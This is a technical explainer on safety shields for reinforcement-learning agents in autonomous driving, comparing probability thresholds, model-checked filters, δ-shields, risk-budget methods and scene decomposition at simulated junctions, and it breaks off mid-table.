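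Bouton and colleagues suggest allowing for these errors with a stricter threshold. If the computed probability may be too high by e, the filter should require λ + e instead of λ. With λ = 0.9999, this works only if e is below 0.0001, since no probability exceeds 1. They give no estimate of e for their grid, so it's unclear whether any stricter threshold would be enough.

A finer grid would reduce the error. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) proves for a related safety problem that the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the size of the cells. But for the ego vehicle and one other car, making the grid ten times finer in position and speed multiplies the number of combinations by about 10,000, to roughly 1.6 billion. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the next state change smoothly with the current state, which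 isn't true in the simulated junction because the random part of each acceleration is exactly −1, 0 or +1 m/s².

Another approach builds the error into the model. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes methods in which each state represents a region instead of a single point, and each transition can have a range of probabilities. If "go" succeeds with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, depending on where in the region the car is, a cautious filter uses 0.96. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success in the continuous system, though a coarse grid may make the ranges so wide that few actions pass.

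### The results at the junction

In the simulation, the other car yields to pedestrians and gives way when it turns left. It uses the time to collision to decide when to cross, and otherwise follows the Intelligent Driver Model. If there is no other car or pedestrian, one appears at the next step with probability 0.7.

Bouton and colleagues compared four ways of driving. The first agent in the table picks actions at random from the safe set. The rule-based driver follows rules similar to those of the other simulated cars. The other two use deep Q-learning, one without the filter and one with it. Each cell gives the share of 10,000 runs that ended in a collision and the average number of steps to the goal.

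| Agent | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, filtered | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Rule-based | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Learning, unfiltered | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Learning, filtered | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

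The random agent is a good test of the filter because it has learned nothing, so only the filter can have kept it from colliding. An agent at the start of training behaves much like the random agent, which explains why the filtered learner had no collisions during training either. Learning then made the car three to four times faster.

With a single car to avoid, the filtered agent needed 52% more steps than the unfiltered one but had about 20 fewer collisions in 10,000 runs. With a single pedestrian, the filtered agent was both safer and faster. Bouton and colleagues don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that the unfiltered agent has to learn from penalties when a pedestrian is dangerous, and it sometimes hesitates unnecessarily. The filtered agent never experiences a collision and only has to learn to be quick.

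In Bouton and colleagues' results, the rule-based driver caused far fewer collisions than the unfiltered learning agent when there was only a pedestrian. This contradicts their statement that both learning agents beat the rule-based driver in safety and speed.

None of the tested collision penalties closed the gap between the two learners. A penalty of 1.5 gave the fewest collisions among those that left the unfiltered agent at least as fast as the random one.

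### What 10,000 runs without a collision prove

If each run ends in a collision with probability p, the chance of seeing no collisions in 10,000 runs is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is 0.0003. Zero collisions therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above 0.0003, three times the 0.0001 that the threshold permits. Drug researchers use the same calculation when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls it the rule of 3 because the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of patients.

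An agent that collided at the permitted rate of 0.0001 per run would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision. At twice that rate, the chance would still be 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than permitted would require about 30,000 runs without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

Pooling the results gives a tighter bound. The two filtered agents had no collisions in any of the three scenarios, which makes 60,000 runs if each agent drove 10,000 times in each scenario. The average collision rate across the six combinations of agent and scenario is then below 0.005% with 95% confidence, although the rate in any one combination could be several times higher. Even without pooling, the lowest collision rate for unfiltered learning, 0.20%, is more than six times the upper limit for a filtered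 agent in a single scenario.

The filter's transition model described the same simulated traffic that was used in the test, so the runs could reveal mistakes in the grid, the interpolation or the program, but not in the assumptions about drivers and pedestrians.

### Connecting a model checker to recorded traffic

Building a transition model for every junction by hand would take a lot of work. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) automates part of it. It takes scenarios from CommonRoad, an open-source toolset with almost 4,000 scenarios based on real driving, and converts them into models for UPPAAL, a model checker for real-time systems. The models include the road layout, the obstacles, the goal, and functions that test whether the ego vehicle has hit something or left the road.

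UPPAAL treats driving as a game between the ego vehicle and its environment. It searches this game exhaustively to find every action after which the vehicle can still avoid collisions and stay on the road, whatever the environment does within the model's rules. The search ignores probabilities, so there is no λ to choose. In the small example, this filter would forbid "go" in W even if the risk were one in a billion.

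The property is also weaker in that it doesn't require the vehicle to reach its goal. The filter allows the vehicle to wait until the planning time ends, or to go straight on and turn back later. Reinforcement learning then searches for a good route among the safe actions, with no guarantee that it will find one.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on a laptop in ten scenarios. Finding the safe actions took 0.05 to 29 seconds, and learning took 1 to 25 seconds. The slowest scenario was the only one in which the two moving obstacles were close to the ego vehicle. These times are short partly because the vehicles started near their goals and the planning time was limited to ten units. When Gu and colleagues extended one scenario, the time to find the safe actions grew exponentially with the length of the drive, while the time to learn within them grew linearly.

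Delayed information can also increase computing time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports experiments in the driving simulator CARLA with a filter that must prevent collisions with another car even though information about that car arrives late. Computing the filter took between 1.5 and 167 seconds, depending on the delay.

In a follow-up, *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) recommends two checks before learning starts. One is whether a safe route to the goal exists, since training is pointless without one. In a left-turn scenario, this check took less than 3 seconds, while computing the filter took about 35.

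The other check is whether the vehicle's data are precise and frequent enough. A controller that reads its sensors at intervals can miss a collision that begins and ends between two readings. To test this, Gu rounded all values to one decimal place and lengthened the interval. In 100 simulated runs, the filtered car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the distance Gu defines as unsafe, but with finer settings it never did. Coming this close is a warning sign but not yet a failure of the filter, which only has to prevent collisions. The unsafe distance is three times the distance that counts as a collision.

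Gu also measured whether the filter speeds up learning. With an ordinary reward function, learning took 16.0 seconds with the filter and 310.8 without it. Even including the 34.8 seconds spent computing the filter, the filtered agent finished in about a sixth of the time. But another agent without a filter needed only 15.1 seconds because its rewards came from a reward automaton, a small state machine that stops all rewards from growing while the car is too close to an obstacle. A well-designed reward can evidently make learning just as fast, although it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid collisions.

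UPPAAL's exhaustive search can't handle every kind of continuous motion. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents an extension that divides the state space into cells. In principle, it allows an action in a cell only if every possible outcome, from every point in the cell, lies in a safe cell. On a coarse grid, this rule forbids more actions, sometimes all of them, but unlike interpolation it doesn't allow unsafe ones. In practice, the tool can't examine infinitely many points, so it simulates outcomes from a regular pattern of points in each cell and may miss a rare outcome.

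Brorholt and colleagues apply the tool to four systems, none of them a vehicle. One is a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. Its grid has 1.43 million cells, and computing the filter took 218 seconds. Merging neighbouring cells with the same safe actions left 2,972 regions, which would fit more easily into the memory of a small on-board computer. None of 10,000 test runs with the ball was unsafe, which they report as a failure probability between 0 and 0.00053, with 99% confidence.

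## Does a limit on the risk of each action limit the risk of the whole drive?

The left-turn filter allows an action only if its goal-reaching probability is above λ = 0.9999. This probability assumes that the car follows the safest policy after the action, but a learning agent can instead take one barely permitted action after another. The threshold therefore does not by itself guarantee that the car will complete at least 9,999 turns in 10,000 without a collision, although Bouton and colleagues write that the guarantee carries over to the trained policy.

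Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between an action without risk and a faster one that causes a collision with probability 0.00009. Suppose also that the safest policy is certain to reach the goal if there is no collision. The probability of reaching the goal if the agent takes the faster action is then 0.99991, so the filter always allows it. Bouton and colleagues' filtered agent needed about 28 steps to turn left past a car and a pedestrian. An agent that took the faster action at all 28 steps would collide with probability 1 − 0.99991²⁸, or about 0.25%. That is 25 times the 0.01% limit that λ seems to set.

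Their agent can't have driven like this in the simulation, because a collision risk of 0.25% per run would have produced about 25 collisions in 10,000 runs, and there were none. The simulated traffic probably helped, because each random change in the other car's acceleration or the pedestrian's speed has a probability of one third, so few actions can have a risk above zero but below 0.0001. Real roads have many such small risks, since any driver may brake hard for no visible reason.

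The threshold limits the risk of a run if the number of steps is limited. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk limits of the individual steps add up to no more than ε, the risk of the whole run is at most ε. With a limit of 0.0001 per step, the risk over 28 steps is at most 0.28%, so the constructed case is close to the worst possible. To keep the risk of a 28-step turn within 0.0001, an engineer could set the limit for each step to 0.0001 / 28, which means raising λ to about 0.9999964. If a turn can take any number of steps, the limits have to shrink as it goes on. They could start at 0.00005 and halve each time, but by the tenth step the limit would be only about one in ten million, and errors in the computed probabilities would have to be even smaller.

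### The car that waits for ever

A car that never moves violates the left-turn property, yet the filter may allow every one of its actions. In the example with the waiting state W, "wait" has a goal-reaching probability of 1 at every step, because a car that waits now can still cross later. An agent that always waits therefore takes only permitted actions, but its actual probability of reaching the goal is 0.

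Bouton and colleagues' agents reached the goal only because discounting and, in some versions, step penalties made waiting less rewarding. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why a filter can't easily make an agent go. Unlike a collision, a failure ever to cross can't be detected from a finite record of a drive, because a waiting car might still cross later. A filter can keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach the goal, such as a drone having too little battery left to get there. That is enough to reach the goal if the agent keeps exploring at random, because it will eventually try every permitted action. But Bouton and colleagues switch random exploration off after training, so the filter would have to force the car to go at some point, perhaps just before the agent would have gone anyway.

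A deadline makes waiting count as failure, but it also makes arriving late count as no better than crashing. If the car in W has three steps left, "wait" succeeds with probability 0.9925, which passes a threshold of 0.99. With two steps left, "wait" has a probability of 0.985 and "go" has 0.97, so neither passes. The safest policy by this measure then waits once more and goes at the last step whether or not the road is clear, at a 3% risk of a collision. A designer who doesn't want that needs separate limits for lateness and collisions.

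### Comparing each action with the safest one

A fixed threshold also causes trouble when every action is risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. They developed the method independently of Bouton and colleagues. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of harm that is still achievable afterwards. With a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the filter allows an action if

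δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

Suppose three actions have collision risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ = 0.5, the filter allows risks of up to 4%, so the agent can choose either of the first two actions. A threshold of λ = 0.9999 would reject all three. The safest action always passes the filter that uses δ, so the safe action set is never empty. But if the safest action has no risk, this filter rejects every action with any risk, even one in a billion, unless δ is 0.

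Jansen and colleagues compute the risk over only ten steps, partly because errors in the model add up over a longer horizon. If the agent makes no progress, they lower δ so that it may take more risk, and they restore the old value once it moves on.

Jansen and colleagues tested their filter on the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse with forklifts. Across 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the filter raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the filter, although the filter raised its average score from −129 to 340. A game ends only when Pac-Man eats all the dots or a ghost catches him, so the ghosts caught the filtered agent every time. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

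Even if a filter limits the risk of each action, a series of bad choices can still lead to harm with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that ends in a bad state with probability 10%. At the last step, a 10% risk is unavoidable. An agent that always chooses the safe action has a total risk of 10%. If it takes one risky action, the total is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With δ = 0.5, the filter allows the risky action at the first step because half of its 19% total risk is less than the 10% risk of playing safe. The same comparison allows the risky action at the second step. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

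Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter filter that assumes the agent will make the riskiest choices later. In the three-step example, this filter would assign a risk of 19% even to the safe first action, because the agent might take the risky action afterwards. With a limit of 10%, it would reject both actions, although an agent that always takes the safe action stays within the limit.

The remaining option is for the filter to remember which risks the agent has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues against this because such a filter is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. A car that took a risk a minute ago without crashing is in no more danger now than a car that took no risk. But over thousands of drives, some cars that take such a risk will crash, and a limit on the risk of a whole drive has to count them. Filters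 without memory are still used. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

### Why no filter can allow every safe policy

Ideally, a filter would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. If the limit is zero, a filter can do both by blocking every action that would leave the agent with no sure way to avoid harm. Heck and colleagues prove that for limits between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no filter can do both.

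Their proof uses a simple example, a fork in the road. The car ends up on the left or the right at random, with equal probability. On either side the agent can stop, which is safe, or go, which ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. An agent that goes only on the left, or only on the right, crashes half the time and is within the limit, but an agent that goes whichever side it is on always crashes.

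Suppose the car is on the left and the agent chooses "go". If the filter blocks this, it interferes with an agent that goes only on the left. If the filter allows it, it must block "go" on the right, or an agent that goes on both sides would always crash. But then it interferes with an agent that goes only on the right. To avoid this, the filter would need information about what the agent would have done on the other side, which isn't available from a single run. A crash limit of 50% is far too high for a car, but Heck and colleagues extend the example to every limit between 0 and 1.

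### Optimistic and pessimistic filters

Since a filter can't know what the agent would have done elsewhere, it has to assume something. Heck and colleagues' optimistic filter assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices, and their pessimistic filter assumes the most dangerous ones. The optimistic filter keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) × [ Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ) ]

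Here V(sₖ) is the lowest achievable risk in the state at step k, and Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice dₖ. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the run's exact history up to that step. The incurred risk may not exceed the overall limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

In the three-step example, suppose the limit is 20% and the agent tosses a coin between the risky and the safe action at the first step. The lowest achievable risk is 0.19 after the risky action and 0.10 after the safe one, so the average for the coin toss is 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.10 = 0.045. The filter allows an incurred risk of up to 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so it allows the coin toss.

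The pessimistic filter starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and requires the agent to reduce it by at least 0.071. After the coin toss, the highest possible risk averages 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, a reduction of only 0.0405. The filter therefore replaces the coin toss with the safe action, which reduces the highest possible risk by 0.081. Because this exceeds the required 0.071, the agent can take the risky action at the second step, and its total risk is 19%.

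The optimistic filter can fail in this example. Suppose that after the coin toss the agent always takes the risky action at the second step. If the toss led to the risky action first, the car reaches the second step with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the incurred risk rises by 0.45 × 0.09 to 0.0855. If the toss led to the safe action, the incurred risk rises by 0.5 × 0.09 to 0.09. Both totals are below 0.10, so the filter never intervenes. But the agent's actual risk is 23.05%, the average of 27.1% and 19%, which is over the limit. The filter misses this because, after either result of the toss, it calculates the risk as if the agent would have taken the safe action at the second step after the other result.

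The error grows with the number of possible sequences of events. In Bouton and colleagues' junction, the other car and the pedestrian together have nine equally likely random changes per step, so after five steps any particular sequence has a probability of at most 1 in 59,049, or about 0.000017. Even driving straight into the pedestrian would then use up only about a sixth of a total risk allowance of 0.0001, so an optimistic filter would be almost useless there.

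### Filters built from recorded choices

The pessimistic filter keeps to the limit, but it blocks more than necessary. At the fork, it blocks "go" on both sides, although it could allow "go" on one side and still keep to the limit. Heck and colleagues call a filter saturated if it keeps to the limit and couldn't allow any further policy without breaking that limit. One saturated filter for the fork allows "go" only on the left, and another only on the right. Others allow it with some probability on each side, as long as the two probabilities add up to no more than 1.

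Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated filter always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. Instead, they start with a filter that allows only the safest actions and add recorded choices one at a time, each stored with everything that led up to it. After each addition, the program computes the highest risk any agent could run under the new filter, and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The order matters, because choices of little use can take up the permitted risk before better ones are considered.

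The records can come from a log or from the agent's current training. If they come from current training, the filter blocks a new choice the first time and can allow it only from the next run, because changing the filter during a run would break the guarantee. At the fork, for example, the filter would let a car on the left go because nothing on the right has permission yet, and it would let a car on the right go for the same reason.

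The experiments used four small simulations, none with road traffic. The table shows two of them, a drone that delivers parcels and a power-management system. In both, a "greedy" agent that ignores safety runs for 50 steps with a risk limit of 5%. This variant of the δ-shield uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

| Filter | Drone: risk | Drone: actions allowed | Power: risk | Power: actions allowed |
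|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| δ-shield | 0.1% | 21.1% | 47.9% | nearly 100% |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 16.1% | nearly 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| Built during use | 4.9% | 25.4% | 4.7% | 83.9% |

The δ-shield was almost as strict as possible with the drone and had no effect on the power system, so its parameter is hard to set. The pessimistic filter was no more useful than allowing only the safest actions. The two constructed filters used nearly all the permitted risk without exceeding it, but with the drone this gave the agent little extra freedom. With a limit of 20%, the filter built from a log allowed 65.6% of the drone's actions.

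Speed wasn't a problem, since even the filter built during use checked at least 700 actions a second and needed less than 500 megabytes of memory. The need for matching records is a more serious obstacle for driving. When the drone acted at random, the filter built from a log allowed only the safest actions, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a whole history. Real traffic never repeats itself exactly either. Heck and colleagues also tested filters that consider only the current state. These sometimes allowed more, as with the random drone, but often much less.

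### A risk allowance that travels with the car

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a different remedy, in which the agent has to plan its risks. Each state includes an additional number q, the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there on. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance q′ for every state that may come next. These allowances must satisfy two conditions:

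Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × q′(s′) ≤ q  and  q′(s′) ≥ V(s′)

The first condition keeps the average of the new allowances at or below the old allowance. Under the second, no new allowance can be lower than the lowest risk achievable in its state. In a collision this risk is 1, so any chance of a collision uses up part of the old allowance.

This solves the constructed case at the start. With a limit of 0.0001, taking the faster action once uses up 0.00009 and leaves about 0.00001 if all goes well. The agent can then take that action again only by choosing at random, with a probability of about one in nine. In the three-step example with a limit of 20%, an agent that takes the risky action first has an allowance of (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.9 = 0.111 left, and a second risky action would require an allowance of 0.19. An agent that takes the safe action first still has the full 0.20 and can take the risky action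 next.

At the fork, the agent can give the left an allowance of 1 and the right an allowance of 0, or the reverse, but it has to decide before it knows where it will end up. The allowances give the filter the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof, so every policy that respects the limit becomes possible.

Every policy that obeys these rules provably keeps to the limit, both during and after training. The best policy under the rules is also provably as good as the best safe policy overall, provided the values V are exact. If the program can only approximate V, it must use an upper bound on V. The guarantee covers only the avoidance of harm, so an agent that waits forever satisfies it.

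Adding the allowance to the state makes the learning problem larger. If an engineer divided the allowance into 100 levels, the 161,772 combinations of states for the ego vehicle and one other car would become about 16 million. A neural network can take the allowance as a continuous input instead, but the agent still has to learn how to use it. The agent also has more to choose at each step. In the left turn with a car and a pedestrian, where each step has nine possible outcomes, it has to choose nine allowances along with its acceleration.

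In tests on a data buffer, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, the agent stayed within limits of 0.1% to 5% throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unfiltered agent, but took much longer in two worlds where the shortest route runs through lava, because it had to find a bridge or a way around. Agents trained to respect a constraint by two established methods also learned to stay within the limit, but they earned less reward.

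All this requires a known model of whatever affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea of a risk budget to models with uncertain transition probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a known model, but its limit is approximate and applies to the expected discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision at step 28 counts less than a quarter as much as an immediate one, so a limit on discounted cost is weaker than the same limit on the probability of a collision.

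### One turn, one drive, one year

The following table sets out what each filter guarantees for a complete run if its model of the traffic is correct.

| Filter | Guarantee for a complete run | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold λ | Risk of at most (1 − λ) × number of steps | Limited number of steps; safest policy as the fallback |
| δ-shield | No limit on the total risk | – |
| Optimistic | No limit on the total risk, but no interference with safe policies | Complete MDP known |
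| Pessimistic, or built from records | Total risk within the limit | Complete MDP known |
| Risk allowance | Total risk within the limit, and the best safe policy remains possible | Safety-relevant part of the MDP known; upper bound on the lowest achievable risk |

But each run in Bouton and colleagues' simulation is a single left turn, and risk adds up over turns just as it does over steps. If a filter limits the risk of each turn to 0.01%, a drive with twenty such turns can still have a risk of 0.2%. A car that makes ten a day could have about a 31% chance of a collision within a year. To keep the risk for a whole year to 0.01%, the filter would have to limit each turn's risk to about 3 in 100 million. A model that rounds positions to the nearest 2 metres is unlikely to be that accurate.

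## How does the method cope with many road users and imperfect sensors?

A joint table of goal-reaching probabilities for the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian covers about 23 million combinations of states. With four actions and 4 bytes per number, it takes about 375 megabytes. Each additional car has 793 possible states, so adding a second car raises the total to 18.6 billion combinations and almost 300 gigabytes. A third raises it to about 15 trillion combinations, and city junctions often have more road users than that.

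Bouton and colleagues used two separate filters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) instead computed a joint table for one car and one pedestrian. A joint table can account for a car being less dangerous to the ego vehicle when it yields to a pedestrian.

For busier scenes they reuse the same table. At each step, the program splits the scene into every possible trio of the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian, and looks up each trio as if nobody else were there. The goal-reaching probability of an action is the lowest value among the trios:

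P(s, a) = min P(sᵢ, a)

where sᵢ is the state of trio i. An action therefore passes the filter only if it passes in every trio. The program combines the agent's Q values in the same way, so the agent also needs training with only one car and one pedestrian.

### What the lowest probability leaves out

Suppose the ego vehicle avoids each of seven approaching cars with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, it avoids all seven with probability 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, but the minimum of the seven probabilities is still 0.99. Similarly, an action that avoids each car with probability 0.99991 would pass a filter with λ = 0.9999, although the joint risk is 0.063%, about six times what λ permits for a single action.

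Bouton and colleagues mention the opposite error, that the minimum could be too cautious in a crowd. This can happen when road users affect each other. If a pedestrian has stopped one car, the car behind it can't reach the junction either, but the trio with the second car leaves out the first, so the road ahead of the second car appears clear. If road users don't affect each other, any error in the minimum makes it too high, because an additional danger never makes the goal easier to reach.

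Adding up the risks instead would work for the seven cars, since 7 × 0.01 gives a joint risk of 0.07. But it wouldn't help when two cars require opposite reactions. Suppose the ego vehicle is turning left onto a street with right-hand traffic. It first has to cross the near lane, where car A is coming from the left, and then join the far lane, where car B is coming from the right. If only A were there, the ego vehicle could enter the near lane and accelerate out of it in time, and if only B were there, it could stop in the near lane until B had passed. Entering therefore has a safety probability of 1 in both trios, so the minimum is 1 and the risks add up to 0, even though entering ends in a crash when both cars are there.

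One step later, braking has a probability of 0 because of A, and accelerating has a probability of 0 because of B. The safe action set is empty, and the usual fallback of choosing the action with the highest probability can't decide between the actions because they all have the same value.

Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, identify the cause. The value for each road user assumes that the ego vehicle will go on to follow the policy that suits that road user alone. Their remedy is to learn a correction to the combined Q values:

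Q(s, a) ≈ min Q(sᵢ, a) + δ(s, a)

Here δ is a neural network that receives the whole scene, with up to ten pedestrians, and learns the difference between the minimum and the true value. The tests used a simulated crosswalk where an obstacle hides some of the pedestrians. The table shows the average crossing times of the fastest agents that had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

| Combination of Q values | Without correction | With correction |
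|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |

An agent trained on the whole scene from the start, with the same total of one million training samples, took 10.70 seconds. The sum does worse than the minimum because it gives a distant pedestrian as much weight as one directly in front of the car.

This correction makes the agent faster but doesn't fix the filter. Correcting the goal-reaching probabilities in a similar way would turn them into a neural network's estimates, whose accuracy isn't guaranteed. The filter in the scene decomposition study uses the plain minimum.

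### Road users that the sensors miss or misread

The filter needs to know the state to look up a probability, but sensors often can't supply it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions that Waymo reported for its driverless cars between October 2023 and April 2024. In one, a city bus hid a car; in another, a delivery truck hid a cyclist; and in the third, an SUV in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left. The reports mention only minor injuries.

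When the state is uncertain, a program can work with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. An MDP in which the agent receives only imperfect observations is called a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Finding the best policy for every belief is generally intractable, so Bouton and colleagues use two shortcuts, one to form the belief and one to act on it.

Five recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, form the belief. Each network receives 16 numbers that describe the ego vehicle, an obstacle, and what the sensors report about one car and one pedestrian. It estimates the true positions of the car and the pedestrian and how likely each is to be present at all. The networks learn from 3,000 simulated drives of 40 seconds each. Because they start from different random weights and train on different parts of the data, their estimates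 disagree when the observations are ambiguous. In one example, a car disappears behind an obstacle and the networks place it at five different positions, which converge once it comes back into view.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that a particle filter, an established tracking method, would also have worked in their simulation, but they don't compare it with their own method. They also assume that the perception system always recognises a car as the same one it saw a moment ago.

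The second shortcut, known as QMDP, averages the stored values over the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s. If the filter averages its goal-reaching probabilities over five equally weighted estimates, with λ = 0.9999, a single estimate in which the action has a probability below 0.9995 is enough to block it. That is cautious, but five estimates give only a coarse picture. If there is a 1% chance that a car is much closer than it appears, five independent draws from the belief would miss that possibility 95% of the time.

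QMDP also assumes that everything will be visible at the next step. This assumption often does little harm, because the filter blocks an action as soon as it is too dangerous in one of the likely states, and braking is usually safe in all of them. It causes errors when different states require different reactions. Suppose there is only one other car at the left turn, hidden from view, and it could be coming from either side. If the ego vehicle enters the near lane, its probability of staying safe is 1 in both cases, because it could accelerate or stop once it knew which side the car was on. But if the car is still hidden a step later, the ego vehicle has to guess. This is the same error as with cars A and B, except that the conflicting plans now belong to two possible states instead of two road users.

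An agent that plans as if it will see everything at the next step also has no reason to creep forward for a better view. Bouton and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because driving towards the goal improves the view anyway. Bouton's later thesis, *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving* (2020), introduces a new way to compute probabilistic safety guarantees for partially observable problems.

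To account for road users that no sensor has detected yet, the program always adds one car and one pedestrian marked as absent. In the transition model, an absent road user can appear at the beginning of a lane or crosswalk at any step, so the filter never treats an empty road as certain to stay empty. The model does not cover a car that pulls out of a driveway halfway along the lane.

Taken literally, this rule also loses much of the benefit of the joint table. A car that yields to a pedestrian may be harmless in the trio with that pedestrian. But the car is also in a trio with the absent pedestrian, where it has nobody to yield to, and the minimum comes from that more dangerous trio.

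### Five tests at a T-junction

In every test, the ego vehicle starts from a standstill at a T-junction without stop signs.

| Test | Other road users | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| a | One car driving straight on | Noisy |
| b | One car driving straight on, hidden at first | Noisy |
| c | One car and one pedestrian | Perfect |
| d | One car turning left, which yields if the ego vehicle has already started | Perfect |
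| e | A steady flow of cars and pedestrians, with obstacles | Noisy |

The noisy sensors have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 m/s in speed. They miss a visible road user 10% of the time, and when nobody is visible they report someone 10% of the time. If misses are independent, the chance of missing a visible car three times in a row is one in a thousand, so remembering earlier steps corrects most misses. Real misses may last longer, because glare that hides a pedestrian in one image probably hides him in the next.

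Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations. In test a, the rule-based driver collided more often when it used the raw sensor data than when it used the five networks. The unfiltered learning agent collided more often than the rule-based driver, even with the networks. In test b, the filtered agent had no collisions and was about as fast as the others. In tests c and d, the unfiltered agent was the fastest and had the most collisions.

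Crossing times were similar in the first four tests, but in test e the unfiltered agent was about twice as fast as the rule-based driver. That driver crosses only if an approaching car couldn't reach the junction in time even at full acceleration, and such gaps are probably rare in steady traffic. The filtered agent was about as fast as the unfiltered one and much safer.

Only test e has enough traffic for several cars' risks to add up or for cars like A and B to arrive together. Its result suggests that the minimum works reasonably well in practice. It can't show how far the minimum is from the true probability, because that would require the joint table, which nobody can compute.

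Computing time also limits the method. At every step, the program has to evaluate every trio for each obstacle. With three cars and two pedestrians in view, plus the absent car and pedestrian, there are 4 × 3 = 12 trios per obstacle. The time grows linearly if only the number of cars increases, but doubling both cars and pedestrians roughly quadruples it. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, choosing an action took longer than the decision step of 0.1 seconds. Bouton and colleagues suggest evaluating the trios in parallel or lengthening the step to 0.5 seconds. With the longer step, an ego vehicle moving at 8 m/s would travel 4 metres between decisions instead of 0.8.

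### Newer filters for uncertain and hidden states

A filter can require an action to be safe in every possible state, rather than averaging over the states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses images with known states to work out how many candidate states a perception program must list so that the list contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The filter then allows only actions that are acceptable for every state on the list.

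The method was tested on a simulated robot that uses a camera to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway, with 15 possible states and three steering commands. With 95% lists, the robot failed less often and completed more runs than with an ordinary filter, which assumed the camera's estimate was correct. With 99% or 99.5% lists, it failed even less often, but the lists grew so long that often no action was acceptable for every state on them. The robot then counted as stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary filter.

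A list with a 95% chance of containing the true state at each step gives weak protection over a whole run. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains the true state at all of 30 consecutive steps is only 21%. The 95% figure also applies only to images like those used for calibration. Those images came from random positions, but a filtered robot visits some positions more than others. Like QMDP, the filter also assumes perfect perception after the current step.

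Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, deal with pedestrians who may step out from behind a parked truck. They first estimate the probability of avoiding a collision from each position and speed by simulating many drives in which the car brakes as soon as it sees a pedestrian. As long as this probability is above a required level, the car keeps its normal controller. If it falls below that level, the filter allows only accelerations that raise it again. For example, a shortfall of 0.05 has to shrink at a rate of at least 0.01 per second.

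Experiments in CARLA compared the filter with a worst-case controller, which brakes at any estimated risk, and with TransFuser, a driving model trained on demonstrations. Each table cell gives the travel time and the share of 50 runs without a collision.

| Starting distance and speed | Permitted risk | Filter | Worst-case controller | TransFuser |
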